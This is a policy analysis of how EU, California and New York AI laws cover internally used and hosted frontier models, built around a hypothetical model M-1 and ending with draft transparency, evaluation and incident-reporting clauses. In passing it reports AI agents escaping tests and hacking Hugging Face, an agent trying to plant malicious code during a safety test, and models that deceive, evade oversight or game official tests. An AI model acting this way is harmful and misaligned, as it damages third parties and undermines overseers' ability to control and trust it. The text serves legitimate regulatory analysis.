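The same recital then appears to exempt internal models. In the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the duties for models should "in any case not apply" to certain purely internal processes. But in the next sentence, models with systemic risk, such as M-1, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

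On one reading, the word "always" limits the exclusion, so the duties apply to M-1 even when only staff use it. The order of the sentences supports this, as does the stated reason that these models could have significantly negative effects. On the other reading, an obligation is "relevant" only once a model is on the market, and the exclusion's "in any case" is as emphatic as "always". The first reading makes better sense of the recital, but the case for covering M-1 relies on the recital twice, once to treat the model as on the market and once to override the exclusion. A court that gave the articles more weight could decide that nothing in them extends the model rules to own use.

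#### The research exemptions

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Marlow might claim that everything its staff do with M-1 is research towards M-2. Pistillo answers that the article covers work on a model before anyone deploys it, not work done with the model afterwards. On this view, training M-1 is exempt, but M-1 loses the exemption once Marlow puts it into service as an assistant, even if staff use it to help train M-2. This reading is convincing for a finished assistant, but harder to apply to a half-trained version that engineers test for faults and gradually come to depend on.

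Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company builds and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". To work out what counts as scientific, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH distinguishes laboratory research under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year, from research aimed at developing a product. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to deceive in order to study deception would be exempt. M-1 would not be, because Marlow uses it to build products.

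Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and under EU data protection law, scientific research includes privately funded work and technological development. Even under such a broad definition, Marlow would have to show that science was M-1's *only* purpose.

#### The Commission's position

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines list nine examples of placing a model on the market. The last is internal use, but only where the model's work is essential to a product or service for outsiders or affects people's rights in the EU. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this. Pistillo cites the example in support of covering internal use but leaves out these two important conditions. If M-1 writes most of the code for a product that Marlow sells in Europe, Marlow could hardly call that work inessential. A model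 that only helps researchers plan experiments might meet neither condition. It is unclear from the example whether systemic risk would make a difference.

Whether Marlow plans to release M-1 may matter too. The Commission says a model's lifecycle begins with the main training run, and it expects providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks throughout the lifecycle. If Marlow intends to sell M-1 in Europe next year, staff use this year is therefore part of the lifecycle of a model that the Act will cover. But Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) says the guidelines give no significant explanation of how the duties apply before a model reaches the market, although the Commission had said that the AI Office would clarify this. If Marlow cancelled the release, it could argue that M-1 had never been covered.

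Where the model runs adds another uncertainty. If Marlow ran M-1 in Texas and sent only the results to Paris, the Act might still cover the *system*, because it applies to foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, but that provision doesn't mention general-purpose models.

Regulators might not learn much about an internal model even if the rules cover it. Kwon and Casper say that for internal systems the Code of Practice mainly gives officials a high-level safety framework, because the detailed report on a model is due only when the model is placed on the market. But if an internal model counts as placed on the market under Recital 97, as they argue it usually does, the detailed report should be due as well.

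### What California and New York require

The American state laws are clearer because they explicitly mention internal use. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states' laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. As a large frontier developer, Marlow must explain in its published framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that M-1 gets around the company's oversight.

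Marlow must send the state a summary of any such assessment. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* directs these summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, and New York's go to the new office in its Department of Financial Services. They are due every three months by default. A developer in California can set another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing, but in New York the office has to agree to the change. The public doesn't see the summaries. New York's office may share them with other government bodies. The California provision that CounselStack reproduces expressly allows the state to share incident reports and employees' reports but doesn't mention these summaries.

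The word "any" may weaken the requirement, because if Marlow did no assessment in a quarter, it would arguably have nothing to summarise. Its framework must describe how it assesses internal risk, but Marlow writes the framework and could commit to only one assessment a year.

Both laws also require the framework to cover how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which Kwon and Casper consider a critical ambiguity because the word could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it or how far the company relies on the results. The ambiguity has a limited effect, since the word appears only in the requirement about this review. Marlow could claim that a trial by forty engineers was not extensive and skip the review, but it would still have to manage the risks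 of that trial and summarise any assessment of them.

The states have few ways to check a summary, and Marlow's employees may be the only people able to contradict it. SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, with monthly updates on the investigation. According to Kwon and Casper, the law protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who noticed M-1 behaving oddly might not qualify. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protections in New York's act.

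### Telling an experiment from use

Developers can reasonably object to treating every internal model as a deployed product. Marlow's researchers might train 300 variants of M-1 in a month and discard nearly all of them. A full risk assessment for each would take far more work than it was worth and, as Kwon and Casper acknowledge, could discourage useful experiments.

They argue that a company should apply the same precautions to internal models that it already applies to comparable models it sells. This would add little work if Marlow planned to release M-1 anyway, since it would only have to do the tests earlier. For a company that never releases a model, all of the work would be new.

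Secrecy is another concern, because both competitors and thieves would want a report on M-1's abilities and the systems it can access, particularly if M-1 were better than anything on the market. Kwon and Casper reply that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already handle sensitive information. American nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies submit trial plans before testing on people. An AI regulator could do something similar, but would need secure facilities and staff who understood what they were reading. The security risk also gives the state a reason to inspect, because a company racing its competitors may put off expensive protection for a model that nobody outside the company knows about.

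The hardest problem is deciding when an experiment has become use. Suppose Marlow's engineers try M-1 on real software faults to see how well it performs, then put the successful repairs into a product. They are both testing the model and relying on it.

Kwon and Casper suggest looking at what the model does, whatever the company calls it. A duty could begin when the company relies on the model for important work, gives it access to sensitive systems or runs it with reduced safeguards. A regulator might ask whether Marlow's product releases would stop if M-1 went offline. Such questions address the actual risk fairly directly, but officials would depend largely on Marlow for the answers.

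A numerical limit is easier to check. A law could define extensive use as, say, use by more than 50 employees or for more than 30 days. But a headcount limit doesn't work when one engineer can direct a thousand AI agents, and Marlow could avoid a time limit by renaming each new version so that the 30 days start again.

Kwon and Casper also mention a limit on the total computing used to *run* a model, which would count use by both people and agents. A common rule of thumb is that running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. M-1 has a trillion weights, so each token takes about 2 × 10^12 operations, and an illustrative limit of 10^23 operations would allow 50 billion tokens. Marlow would reach that limit in ten days if 500 engineers each used 10 million tokens a day, or if one engineer ran 1,000 agents that each used 5 million. An inspector could compare Marlow's figure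 with its data-centre records. But some kinds of training also make a model generate huge amounts of text, so a pure experiment could exceed the limit, while a short, dangerous task could stay far below it.

Triggers based on capability would cover that short task. Kwon and Casper's examples include sophisticated deception, working alone beyond set limits and advanced abilities in biology or chemistry. If M-1 showed one of these in testing, Marlow would have to complete an assessment even if only three people used the model. But the company would have to test M-1 before it knew whether the duty applied. It might also train the model to do well on the official tests without making it safer.

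## How should a rule be written so that hosting does not avoid it?

Hosting avoids a duty when the trigger depends on something that a host never does, such as handing over a copy. The licences and laws compared so far use five kinds of trigger. A legislature could write each of them broadly:

- Transfer: anyone who gives another person a copy of the weights owes the duty.
- Network interaction: anyone who lets people interact with the model over a network owes it, even if they haven't modified the model.
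- Availability: anyone who lets outsiders use or copy the model, by any means, owes it.
- Training or size: anyone who trains a model above a computing threshold, or whose AI business is above a certain size, owes it.
- Use or effect: anyone who uses a model for a listed purpose, such as hiring, or causes a listed harm with it, owes it.

The first table shows who would owe a duty for M-1 under each trigger.

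| Deployment mode | Transfer | Network interaction | Availability | Training or size | Use or effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Marlow | Any host | Marlow and any host | Marlow | The user |
| Licensed copy on a customer's servers | Marlow | The customer | Marlow, and the customer if it serves outsiders | Marlow | The user |
| API | Nobody | Marlow | Marlow | Marlow | The user |
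| Marlow's own chat application | Nobody | Marlow | Marlow | Marlow | The user |
| Another company's cloud | Marlow | The cloud company | Both | Marlow | The user |
| Staff use only | Nobody | Marlow, on a literal reading | Nobody | Marlow | Marlow |

A transfer trigger fails in the three modes where nobody outside Marlow holds the weights. With a network trigger, if Marlow publishes M-1 for download, the rule binds only the hosts, even though Marlow is the company that knows how it trained the model.

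Companies can also rearrange who does what. The second table shows whether four such moves would avoid the duty.

| Move | Transfer | Network interaction | Availability | Training or size | Use or effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company hosts M-1 unmodified | Yes | No | No | Yes for the host, no for Marlow | No |
| One company modifies M-1 and another hosts it | Yes for the host | Yes for the modifier | No | Usually, for both | No |
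| An intermediary relays requests to Marlow | Yes | Arguably, for Marlow | No, if indirect supply counts | No | No, if someone can trace the user |
| Only Marlow's staff use M-1 | Yes | Arguably | Yes | No | Only if the use isn't listed |

The least obvious of these ways to avoid the rule is to use an intermediary. Suppose Marlow sells access only to a reseller, which passes on the public's requests. Marlow could argue that only the reseller's server interacts with M-1. Kaufman's proxy would similarly sit between an AGPL program and its users, hiding the source link from them. An availability trigger should therefore cover supply "directly or through others".

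No single trigger works in every case, but combining two would make somebody responsible in every row of both tables. A training or size trigger would cover Marlow however it offers M-1, including to its own staff. An availability trigger would add the hosts and modifiers. Some writers would instead regulate mainly the developer or the use of the model.

### The case for regulating the developer

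Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier AI laws to cover companies because many risks don't come from any single model. A developer might have a highly capable agent that knows little about biology and a weaker model with dangerous biological data. Together they could pose a risk that neither poses alone. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method without accessing a model. Dozens of small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large model, even though none crosses a training threshold.

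Regulating the company also avoids the difficulty under SB 53 of deciding which changes to a model require a new report. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, Marlow could have to report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in any of its models. It might also have to disclose major decisions, whatever it called them, between those reports.

They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the company's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A medicine normally doesn't become riskier because of something its maker does after shipping it. The comparison fits a hosted model very well, since Marlow can change M-1 every day. It fits published weights less well, because nothing Marlow does later will alter the copies people already have. The decision to publish therefore deserves its own check, even under a law that mainly regulates companies.

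Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. If Marlow spent $700 million, it would fall outside the clause, although M-1 is above every training threshold in current law. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the figure only as an illustration, and they also consider laws that combine spending with training computation. A law that applied to any company meeting either threshold would cover a company that trains one huge model on a smaller budget, as well as one that spends heavily on many small models.

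If Marlow spent $1.2 billion, it might try to avoid a spending test by giving two subsidiaries $600 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking, and that the few companies at the frontier could hardly hide such a split. Their reply is convincing for subsidiaries, but less so if Marlow pays an independent laboratory to do part of the work, so the law should also count research that a company pays others to do.

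*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could game a training threshold if the rules let them leave out repeated computation and discarded branches. Suppose Marlow tries three versions of its next model, M-2, partway through training. It uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the path to the final version and 3 × 10^25 on each of the two it abandons. The total is 1.4 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold, but the final version alone is below it. Counting the abandoned versions seems right if Marlow learned from them, though it would also penalise a developer for bad luck.

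The more serious weakness is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a rule for the largest developers would then miss many of the risks, and say they have no very good answer. Such a rule would also not cover a small company that hosts M-1 with its refusals removed.

### The case for regulating uses

A bank that uses M-1 to decide on loans can treat an applicant unfairly whether it downloads the model or calls Marlow's API. A rule on lending decisions applies in both cases, so it has no service gap. It covers old and small models as well as new and large ones, leaves developers free to experiment, and puts the duty on a company the applicant has heard of. These are strong reasons to use such rules for discrimination, medical advice and other harms that depend on the setting.

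They work much less well for faults that arise in training. If M-1 learned to deceive people, the bank would probably be unable to detect it. And if M-1 broke out of a test at Marlow, as OpenAI's agents did, no customer would have used it.

Legislators also have to predict which uses will matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of Texas's House Bill 1709, which the state considered until March 2025. It would have required companies to assess the impact of AI they used in decisions affecting people's access to jobs, banking and other services. On their reading, the bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment for using a chatbot to help write a job description. A narrower definition would have fixed that problem, but no definition would help the bank find a hidden fault in M-1.

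An effect is a better trigger than a use for rules on incident reporting, because there is nothing to report until something has gone wrong. But it comes too late for rules on transparency and testing, which are meant to help people before any harm occurs.

### Equal coverage without identical duties

A law can cover every deployment mode and still set different requirements for each. The best reason for different requirements is that Marlow can monitor and change a model it hosts but can't recall weights it has published.

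Suppose a month after launch, a researcher finds a prompt that gets M-1 to give real help with making a dangerous virus. If M-1 is behind an API, Marlow can block the prompt within hours, search its logs for anyone else who used it and close their accounts. If the weights are public, Marlow can do little more than warn people. Marlow should therefore have to test more before it publishes the weights, including fine-tuning M-1 to remove its refusals and see what it can do without them, since any user could do the same. For the API, Marlow could do more of the work after launch, by monitoring use and responding to problems.

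Stricter tests before publication burden the developers whose models outsiders can study most freely, and may persuade some of them to keep their weights private. A university with a small budget might give up on publishing. This is a reason to reserve the strictest tests for the most capable models, but not to exempt a model like M-1 from them.

The duties for released and served models should differ only where a company can know or do something in one mode but not the other. Excusing Marlow from monitoring strangers' computers meets this standard. The EU also exempts some open-source developers from appointing a local representative, which fails the standard because publishing weights doesn't make a foreign company easier to contact.

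The duties should also apply separately to releasing a model and to hosting it. Suppose a law exempted open-weight developers from incident reporting because they can't see how people use their models. Marlow could publish M-1's weights, keep nearly all its customers on its own API and stop reporting the incidents it saw there. It should have the same duties as any other host for its API, even if anyone can download the model.

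### Which company owes what

The EU makes the provider of a model responsible for the model, and the provider of a system built on it responsible for the system. In an example from the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that puts someone else's model into a customer chatbot under its own brand is the system provider, while the model's developer remains the model provider. Freshfields, another law firm, describes the same division for cases where a developer supplies a model to a company in the EU that builds it into a system.

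This division works less well for a cloud marketplace. A cloud company that sells plain access to M-1 did not develop the model and arguably offers no system of its own. It might therefore have neither set of duties, even though it holds the logs. The same is true of an independent host that downloads M-1 and sells access to it unchanged.

A modifier that passes the European Commission's one-third test for training computation takes on only some of Marlow's duties. The Commission requires it to document only the changes it made and the new training data it used. This is sensible, because the modifier may know little about the original training.

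The modifier may not know how much computation the original training used, either. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the threshold is then a third of the general thresholds, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. M-1 took 2 × 10^26 operations, so a third of the real figure is about 6.7 × 10^25, twenty times the substitute. A company that used 10^25 operations to modify M-1 would therefore exceed the threshold only if it couldn't find out or estimate Marlow's figure, so its duties would depend on how secretive Marlow was.

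A company that removes M-1's refusals with a little fine-tuning is far below either number. The law should add a test based on what changed. Anyone who knowingly removes or weakens a safeguard and supplies the result to others should have to tell the recipients and report any serious incident they learn of. This would be almost no burden for an honest modifier. A criminal would ignore the requirement, but a host that received a proper notice could not claim it thought the model was the ordinary M-1.

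More generally, a law should assign each duty to the company with the knowledge or control to perform it, and name another company to perform it if the first doesn't. Otherwise Marlow, the modifier and the host could each say the duty belonged to one of the others.

| Task | Who does it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Describe how M-1 was trained and tested | Marlow | The first company to offer M-1 in the jurisdiction |
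| Describe later changes to weights, instructions or filters | The company that made the change | The host |
| Let evaluators test the running service | The host | The company whose name is on the service |
| Keep logs and report misuse | The host | The company that bills the user |
| Assess and report on staff use | Marlow | Its parent company |

The company doing a task could hand it to another company only if that company accepted it in a filing with the regulator. For example, a cloud company might pay Marlow to investigate and report incidents. If Marlow's acceptance lapsed, the duty would automatically return to the cloud company.

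If Marlow disappeared, the first company to offer M-1 locally would be the fallback for disclosure. It should have to publish the information it had and list what was missing, since it couldn't disclose what it didn't know. Requiring it to supply Marlow's full training records would repeat the mistake of MongoDB's SSPL, which required hosts to publish software they had no right to publish.

Hosts also need to know which models the law covers, but they can't measure how much computation Marlow used to train M-1. A public register of covered models would solve this. The law could exempt very small hosts, such as a student who runs M-1 for ten friends, as long as it treated companies under common control as one host.

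### What regulators can do, and what they have done

The EU and California give their regulators very different powers.

| | EU, since 2 August 2026 | California |
|---|---|---|
| Finding covered models | Developers must notify the Commission of models with systemic risk | SB 53 has no register |
| Getting documents | Formal requests under the AI Act | Summaries and incident reports under SB 53; subpoenas in an investigation |
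| Testing a model | The Commission can require access | SB 53 gives no such power |
| Stopping a model | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it | The state has to ask a court |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation of SB 53 |

The EU used its new powers quickly. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September and that they went to more than 30 companies, covering safety in some cases and copyright and transparency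 in others.

On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or recalled a model. A recall would work much better for a model served through Marlow's API than for one that thousands of people had already downloaded.

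The AI Office has also opened separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. The last could be especially useful for hosted models, because a company whose product depends on M-1's API may be the first to notice an undocumented change. The EU needs such sources. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post.

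The first known dispute over California's SB 53 began in February 2026, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. The attorney general's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating. At the time, the office was adding to its expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

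California responded more forcefully to the Hugging Face hack. It opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Alabama had issued its own subpoena in August, announced on the 24th (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a lawsuit against OpenAI (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

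The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Neither law depends on whether a company released a model, so California could sue over an internal test that SB 53's incident rules did not cover. But general laws give developers little guidance on what they must do in advance, and a lawsuit comes after the harm.

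The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are accurate, a state with subpoena power tried for weeks to get a basic list of incidents and failed. Requiring companies to keep such a list and let officials inspect it would be more useful than a larger penalty for the next hack.

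### Records, penalties and private lawsuits

A host should also have to keep a log of each version it runs, its safety tests and its serious alerts, even if it deletes customers' prompts. Whoever changes a filter should have to record the date and the reason. An inspector could then compare Marlow's public change log with its internal one.

Employees may know that a record is false or missing. Whistleblower protection should therefore cover every employee and contractor who works with the model, not only safety staff. It should also cover reports made directly to the regulator, because the manager who receives an internal complaint may be the person who approved the change.

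A penalty has to cost more than compliance. For Marlow, with revenue of $900 million, California's maximum for one violation is about ten hours' revenue, and the EU's 3% is about eleven days' revenue. A federal bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September would instead impose penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A breach that lasted 30 days could cost $7.5 million. Daily penalties suit a missing document, since the company can stop them by publishing it. They suit a false statement less well, because it may do most of its damage on the day the company makes it.

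GPLv3's 30-day cure period is a useful model for handling honest mistakes. If Marlow forgot to record a change to its filters, it could publish the entry within 30 days of a warning and pay nothing. Similarly, for a year from August 2025, the EU's AI Office treated companies as acting in good faith if they had signed the Code of Practice but not yet carried out every commitment. A cure period should not apply to a late incident report or a lie to an evaluator, because a correction a month later would not give people back the chance to act on the truth sooner.

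Private lawsuits would help when officials have too little time or interest. But they can be very slow, as the Vizio case shows, and a customer of Marlow's API would struggle to prove what happened on Marlow's servers. A narrow right to sue seems best, under which any user could ask a court to order publication of a legally required document but could not claim damages. The user would need no secret evidence, because anyone can see that the document is missing. SB 53 does not allow such a suit, since only the attorney general can seek its penalties.

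A proposal published in Lawfare would give enforcement to an industry self-regulatory organisation whose rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers. Developers could appeal to the agency supervising it, and then to a federal court. The organisation might recruit engineers more easily than a government department, but companies might capture it, as the proposal acknowledges. If only frontier developers had to join, independent hosts and modifiers would fall outside it.

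### Three illustrative clauses

The clauses below are only illustrations. They assume a public register of covered models. A developer would have to register a model if its training passed 10^26 operations, counting discarded branches, or if the developer spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Any model made by modifying a covered model would also be covered. "Group" means all companies under common control.

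> **Transparency (illustration).** Anyone who lets people outside its group use or copy a covered model, directly or through others, must publish an up-to-date description of what it offers. The description must name the underlying model and record every change to the weights, system instructions or filters within seven days. The developer must also explain how it trained and tested the model. It must file the same information with the regulator if only its staff use the model.

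A company cannot avoid this clause by hosting M-1 unmodified or by relaying requests to Marlow. If one company modifies M-1 and another hosts it, both have to publish. Marlow might instead set up a joint venture with a large customer, own exactly half of it and claim that the venture's 20,000 employees are insiders. The definition of control would have to specify whether owning exactly 50% counts.

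Marlow could also obey the clause while making important changes hard to find. If it changed its instructions and filters 4,000 times a year, it could record the removal of its virus filter among thousands of spelling corrections. Limiting the log to "material" changes would shorten it but let Marlow decide what was material. A better fix is to require a separate list of every change that makes the model more likely to answer requests it used to refuse. Marlow would have to run the same test requests before and after each change to know whether it belongs on the list.

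> **Evaluation access (illustration).** The developer of a covered model must let evaluators appointed by the regulator test the model and read its training and testing records. This duty starts when anyone relies on the model for work, or 60 days after its main training run ends, whichever comes first. Anyone who runs the model for others must let the same evaluators test the version those users receive.

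The 60-day limit stops Marlow from calling M-1 an experiment indefinitely. But Marlow could train M-1 continuously, so that its main training run never ended, and insist that its engineers were only testing the model. The clause could instead count the 60 days from when M-1 passes the training threshold. Evaluators would then sometimes have to test a half-trained model and might learn little about the final one.

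The regulator should be able to test the model through ordinary accounts, whatever the terms of service say, because a host could give evaluators a more cautious version. The regulator could also fail to appoint any evaluators, through lack of money or political pressure, and the developer would then have no duty in practice. Setting a minimum number of evaluations each year would make that failure visible, though it wouldn't pay for the staff.

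Publishing M-1 would not end the duty either, because the clause also covers Marlow's records and the version that each host runs.

> **Incident reporting (illustration).** Anyone who develops, modifies or runs a covered model must report to the regulator within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that the model helped cause serious harm, or entered a computer system without the system owner's permission. The report must state what the company knows and does not know. The company must also warn the people affected, and any other company that it knows could limit the harm.

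In the payroll attack, Marlow would have the duty for its API, and the cloud company would have it for its marketplace. OpenAI would have had to report the hack of Hugging Face, even though it happened in an internal test. The clause refers to the owner's permission because a rule about a model exceeding "its limits" would reward a developer that set none.

The easiest way for a company to avoid this clause is to not monitor for misuse, so the rule also needs a minimum standard of monitoring. The regulator would have to update that standard as misuse changed.

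The wording also would not have covered Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into a software project during the UK AI Security Institute's test. Anyone may submit code to such a project, so the agent arguably did not enter anything without permission, and the institute knew of no real harm. The rule would cover that case if it included attempts to cause serious harm. It would then also cover many clumsy attempts that had no chance of working, so the regulator might let companies report those together each month.

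If the attacker runs M-1 on a private computer, the payroll company may be the only one that can tell the regulator anything. The company should be able to file a report even if it can't say which model the attacker used, and the regulator should have to read the report.
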